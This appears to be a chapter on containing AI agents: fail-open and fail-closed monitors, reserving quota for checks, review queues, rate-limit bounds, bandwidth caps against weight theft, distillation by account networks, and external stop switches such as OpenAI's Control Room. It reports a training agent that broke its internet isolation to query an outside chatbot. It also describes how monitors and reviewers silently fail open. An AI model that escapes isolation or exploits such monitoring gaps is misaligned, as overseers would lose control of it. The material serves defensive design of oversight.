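A harness that checks whether each reply was filtered can fail closed even though the service fails open. It could hold back any tool call in an unfiltered reply and resend the request, or run the text through its own filter. A harness that checks only the status code will treat the unfiltered reply like any other.

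### The Cloudflare outage

On 18 November 2025, a memory limit in one of Cloudflare's safety checks stopped much of the traffic on its network, which sits between many websites and their visitors (Cloudflare, 2025). The check, Bot Management, scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots.

The model behind the scores reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to judge a request. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes because bots change quickly. To save time and avoid using too much memory, the software sets aside memory for at most 200 features. It was using about 60, well below that limit.

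At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that builds the feature file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew past the limit of 200 features. Cloudflare's newer proxy, the software that routes traffic, had no code to handle a file over the limit, so it crashed and returned error pages.

At first, only part of the database had the change, so each new file could be good or bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. All of Cloudflare's services had recovered by 17:06.

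Other parts of the company's network failed differently.

| Part of Cloudflare | What happened |
|---|---|
| Newer proxy | Visitors got error pages |
| Older proxy | Every request got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Most new logins failed, but people already logged in could continue |
| Email Security | Email arrived as usual, with less accurate spam detection |

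The newer proxy in effect failed closed, though nobody had decided that it should. The older proxy didn't stop traffic itself, but sites that blocked bots stopped traffic because of its default score, while sites that ignored the score were unaffected. A default value can therefore determine how a check fails, even if the engineer who picked it never considered that.

Cloudflare's debugging tools made the failure worse. They automatically add information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that adding it used enough CPU to slow the responses that still worked. Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings, because the login page depended on another check that was down. After the fix, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the settings page for most of an hour.

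A second outage followed on 5 December, when a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, concluded that during the November outage traffic should have continued to flow with a default classification. It also found that in both outages Cloudflare's own access controls had kept staff from the tools they needed.

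Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that the work was complete. New configuration files now normally go to a small part of the network first, and software reverts them automatically if errors rise. If a new file is unreadable, the system keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If that isn't possible, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers chose for that case. Bot Management now fails open. Cloudflare also built backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in an April drill.

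Failing stale works for a check's settings but not for its verdicts. If a monitor can't download today's rules, it can use yesterday's to judge a command it has never seen, but it can't rely on an approval it gave yesterday to a different command.

### When to fail open and when to fail closed

Failing open can be justified because blocking also does harm. For Bot Management, a few hours of less accurate scores would have harmed most websites far less than going offline. Failing closed can also push people towards less safe workarounds. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone had planned to undo emergency changes.

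The case for failing closed is that some harm can't be undone, and a single unchecked action is enough to cause it. Let $p$ be the chance that the missing check would have stopped a harmful action, $H$ the cost of that harm, and $D$ the cost of blocking or delaying the action. Failing open is cheaper on average when

$$pH < D$$

Suppose the probability of harm, $p$, is one in 10,000 and a delay costs $1. For an action that could do $100 of damage, the expected harm is one cent, so failing open is cheaper. For a command that could delete a database worth $1 million, the expected harm is $100, so the harness should block the command.

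Estimating $p$ is difficult. A figure from ordinary days may be much too low if checks tend to fail when agents are behaving unusually, as in the shared-quota example. Operators who justify failing open by pointing to a later check need one that doesn't depend on the same resource. If a filter and a monitor share an API quota, one shortage can disable both.

Delays usually do less harm to agents than to websites. A visitor who gets an error page may leave, but a coding agent can wait a minute for its monitor and then continue. Failing closed is therefore practical more often for agents than it was for Cloudflare. The main exception is when an agent is halfway through a change, such as replacing a customer's subscription, because blocking it at that point can do damage. For such changes, the harness should get all the steps approved before the first begins.

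### Keeping the checks running

Operators can avoid much of this choice by ensuring that the agent runs short of resources before its checks do. In the shared-quota example, each checked command takes one request from an agent and one from the monitor, so 60 requests per minute allow at most 30 checked commands, and two designs reach that limit.

| Design | Commands run per minute | Of which unchecked |
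|---|---|---|
| Shared quota, monitor fails open | 40 | 20 |
| Shared quota, monitor fails closed | 20 | 0 |
| Shared quota, each agent waits until its check succeeds | 30 | 0 |
| Half the quota reserved for the monitor | 30 | 0 |

Reserving half the quota gets 50% more work done than failing closed with a shared quota, because the agents no longer use up requests on commands that the monitor can't check. In general, if an agent's action uses an amount $a$ of some resource and the check uses $m$, the checks need a share of at least

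$$\frac{m}{a+m}$$

If each of an agent's calls costs $0.30 and each check costs $0.05, checking every call takes a seventh of the budget. With a budget of $5.00, that means reserving about $0.71 for checks, and the remaining $4.29 pays for 14 calls. The reserve should be larger than this because some checks will need a second attempt.

How to reserve capacity depends on the resource. If a provider lets customers limit individual workspaces, as Anthropic does, an operator can put the agents in one workspace and cap it below the organisation's limit, leaving the rest for the monitor. Logs can have their own disk volume, so that an agent's build files can't fill it. Under NIST's control AU-4, organisations allocate log storage in advance. A monitor that runs outside the agent's container, with its own guaranteed memory, keeps running if the kernel kills everything in that container.

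A stop command should depend on as little as possible. If it goes through the same model API or login system as the agent's work, it may be unavailable when it is needed, as Cloudflare's engineers found with their own tools. A switch that makes the harness end the agent's processes directly does not depend on either system.

In the table, making each agent wait for its check achieves the same rate as a reserve, and it also adapts if some checks take longer than expected. Linux does this when its audit queue is full. When checks run short, the agent slows down but is still checked. However, the monitor still competes with other users of the quota, and another team's agents could make the wait very long. A reserve prevents that, so the two designs work best together.

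Making an agent wait for a monitor's approval requires some of the same precautions as in Linux. The monitor's own requests must not wait for its approval. The harness also has to pause the agent's deadlines while the agent waits, or a slow check will cause a timeout. After some maximum wait, the harness should save the agent's state and ask a person what to do.

A third remedy is to block only what the agent can't undo. While the monitor is unavailable, the agent could still read files and edit code in its container, but the harness would hold back payments, emails and deletions. Kubernetes' example similarly has a separate check for permission changes. In the shared-quota example, if only one in ten of the 40 commands per minute is irreversible, the monitor needs to check four per minute instead of all 40.

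Ordinary code should sort actions into reversible and irreversible, because a model would need quota to do it. The tool's name isn't enough to go on, since a shell command can list files or erase them, and a web request can fetch a page or send out confidential data. The harness should therefore treat any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible. It should also take a snapshot of the files before any unchecked edits, so that it can restore them if the monitor finds a problem when it has capacity to review the edits. A cap on the number of unreviewed actions keeps the backlog small enough to clear.

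### Human reviewers as a limited resource

A person who approves agents' actions can also work only so fast. If each decision takes two minutes on average, one reviewer can make 30 per hour. If the agents together send 40 requests per hour, the backlog grows by ten every hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 80 requests are waiting, and the reviewer needs another two hours and 40 minutes to clear them.

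Long waits begin before the reviewer is fully occupied, because requests arrive unevenly. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the time per decision varies randomly, the average wait before a reviewer starts on a request is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour and $\mu$ the number the reviewer can handle. With $\mu = 30$, the average wait is eight minutes at 24 requests per hour, 18 minutes at 27, and 58 minutes at 29. An operator who hires just enough reviewers to cover the average load will therefore have agents waiting for most of an hour.

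A reviewer with 80 requests waiting can clear them by reading each one less carefully, or by approving them all. The log then shows 80 approvals and no error like the one an overloaded API would return, although the check has in effect failed open. Operators can look for this by tracking how long each decision takes and by occasionally adding a test request that the reviewer should reject. If decisions get much faster as the queue grows, the approvals are probably less reliable.

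Large services reduce reviewers' load by letting software choose which cases they see. Microsoft explains that in Azure's abuse monitoring, classifiers and pattern detection flag suspicious prompts and replies, which authorised employees may then assess. Each reviewer needs a manager's approval to access the data, so the process also takes a second person's time. This review happens after the model has replied, so it can't stop an agent's email from going out, though it can lead to action against an abusive customer.

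When actions need approval before they run, the harness can limit how many requests are waiting. Once the queue reaches ten, for example, the agents could continue with work that needs no approval and pause when they run out of it. The harness can also group related requests, so that a person approves one plan to delete 200 listed files instead of answering 200 questions, as long as it then allows the agents to delete only those files. Requests for the actions that could do the most harm should go to the front of the queue.

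At night there may be no reviewer, so every approval request needs a rule for when nobody answers. If an action is risky enough to need a person's approval, silence should count as a refusal. The agent can then save its work and ask again in the morning.

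## Can a rate limit contain misuse or a runaway agent?

Many operators let an agent take some risky actions without approval and count on somebody noticing if it goes wrong. A rate limit caps how much the agent can do in the meantime, but it applies equally to harmful and useful actions and stops neither. It helps when the harm comes from many small actions and a person or program steps in before they add up.

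### How much harm fits under a limit

A token bucket that holds $b$ permits and refills at rate $r$ allows at most $b + rT$ actions in a period $T$, as with API requests. If each action does at most $h$ harm, the total harm is at most

$$H(T) \le h\,(b + rT)$$

$T$ is the time from the first harmful action until the agent has actually stopped, which can be much longer than the time between the alarm and the stop.

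Suppose an agent is tidying an inbox, and the harness allows a burst of five deletions and ten a minute after that. If the user stops the agent after three minutes, it has deleted at most $5 + 10 \times 3 = 35$ emails. Without a limit, an agent that deletes ten emails a second would have deleted 1,800 in that time. A three-minute delay is realistic, since Summer Yue spent that long messaging her agent without stopping it.

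The operator can also start from the acceptable loss. If the user can accept losing 20 emails and needs three minutes to react, the rate should be at most $(20 - 5)/3 = 5$ a minute. If the user reacted in six seconds, the original limit would allow six deletions, five of them from the initial burst, so reducing the burst as well as the rate is more worthwhile when the user reacts faster.

The limit slows legitimate work by the same amount. Clearing out 2,000 old newsletters would take more than three hours. The user could avoid the wait by approving a list of those emails for the harness to exempt from the limit.

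The limit also has to require a permit for each deleted email, because 35 tool calls could empty the inbox if one call can delete a whole folder. It must cover every way the agent can delete email. An agent that can write scripts may not need the delete tool, in which case the limit belongs on the mail account's credentials.

### Where the bound stops helping

Any rate limit that lets an agent work at all allows its first action. If that action deletes a production database, one permit is enough to cause the whole loss, and a slower refill doesn't reduce it. The harness has to require approval for such an action or make it reversible. If the delete tool moves emails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, $h$ drops from the loss of an email to the effort of restoring it, and the user has time to notice the deletion.

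The bound also grows the longer nobody is watching. Over an eight-hour night, the inbox limit allows 4,805 deletions. A cap of 100 deletions a day would allow at most 200, with 100 before the count resets at midnight and 100 after.

A rate limit can even make harm harder to notice. A user would probably spot 1,800 emails disappearing in three minutes, but ten deletions a minute looks like ordinary tidying. Alerts should therefore depend on the total number of deletions as well as their rate.

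### Buying time against the theft of a model

A cap on outgoing bandwidth can protect a model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

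The method works because the weights are large. If a thief copies them at full speed, security systems can detect and block the unusual traffic, and staying under the cap takes a long time, during which other defences may detect the intrusion. Anthropic calls its controls preliminary and expects the limits will eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected.

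Anthropic doesn't publish the limit or the size of its models. For illustration, take weights of one terabyte and a cap of one megabyte per second:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

This assumes that the thief needs the full file, has the whole cap available day and night, and can use only one network exit. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

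| Assumption | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| No cap, on a connection of 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| A cap of 1 MB per second | 11.6 days |
| The same cap, but the thief uses only a tenth of it to avoid notice | 116 days |
| The same cap, but a compressed copy a quarter of the size is good enough | 2.9 days |
| Ten exits, each with its own cap of 1 MB per second | 28 hours |

The last row is a reason to limit the total across all exits. A cap this low can still support a text service. At about four bytes per token, 1 MB per second carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 replies at once if each arrives at 50 tokens per second. Images, backups and software updates need far more bandwidth, so it is better to keep the systems that handle them apart from the weights.

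A delay helps more here than in the inbox example, where each deleted email is a separate loss. A model with most of its layers missing is of little use, so stopping the transfer on the tenth day could still prevent nearly all the harm. The cap doesn't protect small secrets, such as a 100-byte password, which would get out in a ten-thousandth of a second.

A network cap also can't stop somebody from carrying the data out on a device. Anthropic considers physical theft and compromised laptops separately, and requires a second person's authorisation for access to the weights. It designed this level of security to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, among others, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Anthropic says it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and describes the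 bandwidth controls as a step towards that.

Setting up the limits improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to unusual traffic, even before the limits were low enough to give strong protection, because Anthropic had to find out which data normally left its systems.

### Many accounts, each under its limit

Someone without access to a model's weights can still copy many of its abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic's terms restrict using Claude's answers to build a competitor.

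Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The average comes to about 670 exchanges per account. Under the limits that Anthropic now publishes for Claude Fable 5.2, an account on the lowest standard tier could send that many requests in ten seconds, if they were short enough to stay within its token limits. A limit on each account was therefore no real obstacle. With $K$ accounts, the bound becomes

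$$N(T) \le K\,(b + rT)$$

and the operator controls $b$ and $r$ but not $K$.

Anthropic says the labs bought access from proxy services with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so $K$ hardly fell.

Much stricter limits would not have solved this. If each account could send only 100 requests a day, 20,000 accounts could still send 2 million a day, or 16 million in eight days. A developer running an ordinary coding agent could use up those 100 requests in one afternoon.

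Stricter limits force an attacker to use more accounts, and coordinated accounts leave traces. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

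Anthropic has responded with tools that look for coordinated activity across accounts, and with stricter verification for the education, security-research and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most. It also shares technical evidence with other labs and cloud providers. A rate limit is more useful when it applies to something harder to obtain in bulk than an email address, such as a verified company or a payment method.

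In one case, Anthropic detected a campaign while it was still in progress, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which says it has high confidence in them, based on network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. The three labs had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique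 in talks that July. Per-account limits are equally weak whether or not the practice is legitimate.

### When an attacker spends the victim's money

Some attackers send requests to an agent just to make its operator pay for them. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, calls this "denial of wallet" and lists it under "unbounded consumption", one of its risks for language-model applications.

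Suppose a shop has a support agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day at $0.30 each. An attacker starts 10,000 conversations an hour, which costs the shop $3,000 an hour, or $24,000 over an eight-hour night. A strict daily cap limits the day's bill to $500 plus a small overshoot, but the attack uses up the $500 in ten minutes, and real customers can't use the agent until the next day.

The cap prevents a large bill but makes an outage easy to cause. An attacker needs fewer than 1,700 conversations to shut down the agent for the day. If the shop relies on its provider's monthly spend cap instead, an attack early in the month could leave it without an agent for weeks, unless someone raises the cap.

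Spreading the budget over the day helps less here than it does with an accidental retry loop. An allowance of about $21 an hour would run out in 25 seconds at the start of every hour, for as long as the attack continued. Splitting the budget by type of customer works better. The shop could reserve $400 a day for customers with an established account and leave $100 for everyone else. Unknown visitors would lose access to the agent after two minutes, but the reserve would cover the shop's normal spending of $300 a day even if established customers accounted for all of it. A smaller limit on each account would stop one stolen account from using up the reserve.

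The shop should also limit the cost of a single conversation. A visitor could upload a very long document, or a web page the agent reads could contain instructions to keep searching. Caps on input length, reply length and tool calls keep a $0.30 conversation from becoming a $20 one.

When the budget does run out, the website can show a help page and a contact form, which cost almost nothing to provide.

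Sometimes it is worth paying to keep the service running while a person responds. With an alert at $500 and a hard cap at $1,500, the shop has 20 minutes to block the attack before the cap stops the agent. This makes sense only if someone is on duty and 20 minutes of service is worth the extra $1,000.

### Stopping a job from outside

A rate limit keeps the harm small until somebody stops the agent, so the stop has to be fast and reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains its most advanced models from training to release. The system includes Control Room, a central switch for research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

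*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a job when its model misbehaves. A monitoring model reviews the running model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests model output, the server checks the job's permission and refuses the request. Servers temporarily store these permissions, so the refusal can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

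This design doesn't rely on each researcher's program having a working stop function. It also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the servers refuse requests from all the jobs it covers. An outage can therefore interrupt a lot of research, but nobody can keep a job running by disabling Control Room. It covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company handles its customer services separately.

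With $T = 35$ seconds, the inbox limit allows at most ten deletions, and the bandwidth cap allows 35 MB to leave, less than 0.01% of the weights. But the 35 seconds begin with the decision to stop, and reaching that decision can take much longer.

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

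The table applies delays like these to the two limits from the earlier examples.

| Time until the agent stops | Emails deleted, at most | Data sent out, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 10 | 35 MB |
| 18 minutes | 185 | 1.1 GB |
| 2.5 hours | 1,505 | 9 GB |
| 8 hours | 4,805 | 29 GB |

Making Control Room instant would shorten a delay like the one in September by only 35 seconds. Removing the wait for a human decision would shorten it far more, and OpenAI has now removed that wait for one kind of event. If monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and alerts the security team.

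Large groups of agents need a shared limit. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each agent had its own inbox limit, the group could take 100,000 actions in 35 seconds. Sharing one inbox limit across the group would prevent this, but each agent could then act only about once every 17 hours. A shared limit is therefore practical only for rare and risky actions, such as contacting an outside server.

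Refusing an agent further model output doesn't stop a script it has already started. To stop the script, the operator has to freeze or kill the processes in the agent's container, and cancel the agent's credentials in case the script is also running somewhere else.

### Throttling compared with pausing

When a monitor raises a doubtful alarm, an operator may want to slow the agent down instead of stopping it. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to review the alarm. In that time, the agent could delete 200 more emails at ten a minute, 20 at one a minute, or none if paused. If the alarm turns out to be false, slowing the agent will have delayed its work by 18 minutes and pausing it by 20, a difference of only two minutes.

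More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the agent is doing harm, $h$ the harm from one bad action and $v$ the cost of delaying one useful action. If the agent runs at a fraction $f$ of its normal rate $r$, the expected cost per minute is

$$r\,\bigl[\,p\,h\,f + (1-p)\,v\,(1-f)\,\bigr]$$

This is a straight line in $f$, so the lowest cost is always at one end. The operator should pause the agent if $ph$ is greater than $(1-p)v$, and otherwise run it at full speed. With a 5% chance of harm, $1 of damage per lost email and a delay cost of one cent, $ph$ is 5 cents and $(1-p)v$ is just under one cent, so pausing is better.

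Throttling an agent is better than stopping it when the stop would itself do harm. Connections may expire during a pause, the agent may be halfway through a change that is dangerous to leave unfinished, or customers may lose a service entirely. In those cases, a slow agent can do much less harm than a fast one while avoiding the problems of a full stop.

A rate limit that is always in force works before anyone suspects a problem. If an agent normally deletes two emails a minute, a limit of ten a minute rarely delays it, but takes effect at once if the agent starts deleting ten a second.

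### Using the time

A rate limit gives the operator time to stop an agent. Within that time, a monitor has to detect the problem, and a person or program with the authority to act has to stop the agent and everything it has started. A bandwidth cap that delays a theft by 11.6 days is of little use if the security team reviews its traffic once a month.

Operators can measure the delay with a drill. They have a test agent delete marked emails in a copy of an inbox, without telling the people on duty when, and time how long the deletions continue. They should also run the drill at night, since the slowest response determines the bound.

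When no one is available, the harness can allow a fixed number of deletions, such as 35, and then block any more until a person has reviewed them and renewed the allowance. This limits the loss to 35 emails, however long the person takes to return. However, an agent that is working correctly may also have to wait all night.

If a drill takes two and a half hours and the user still can't accept losing more than 35 emails, the rate would have to fall to one deletion every five minutes. At that speed the agent is hardly worth using, so the operator would do better to make the stop automatic.
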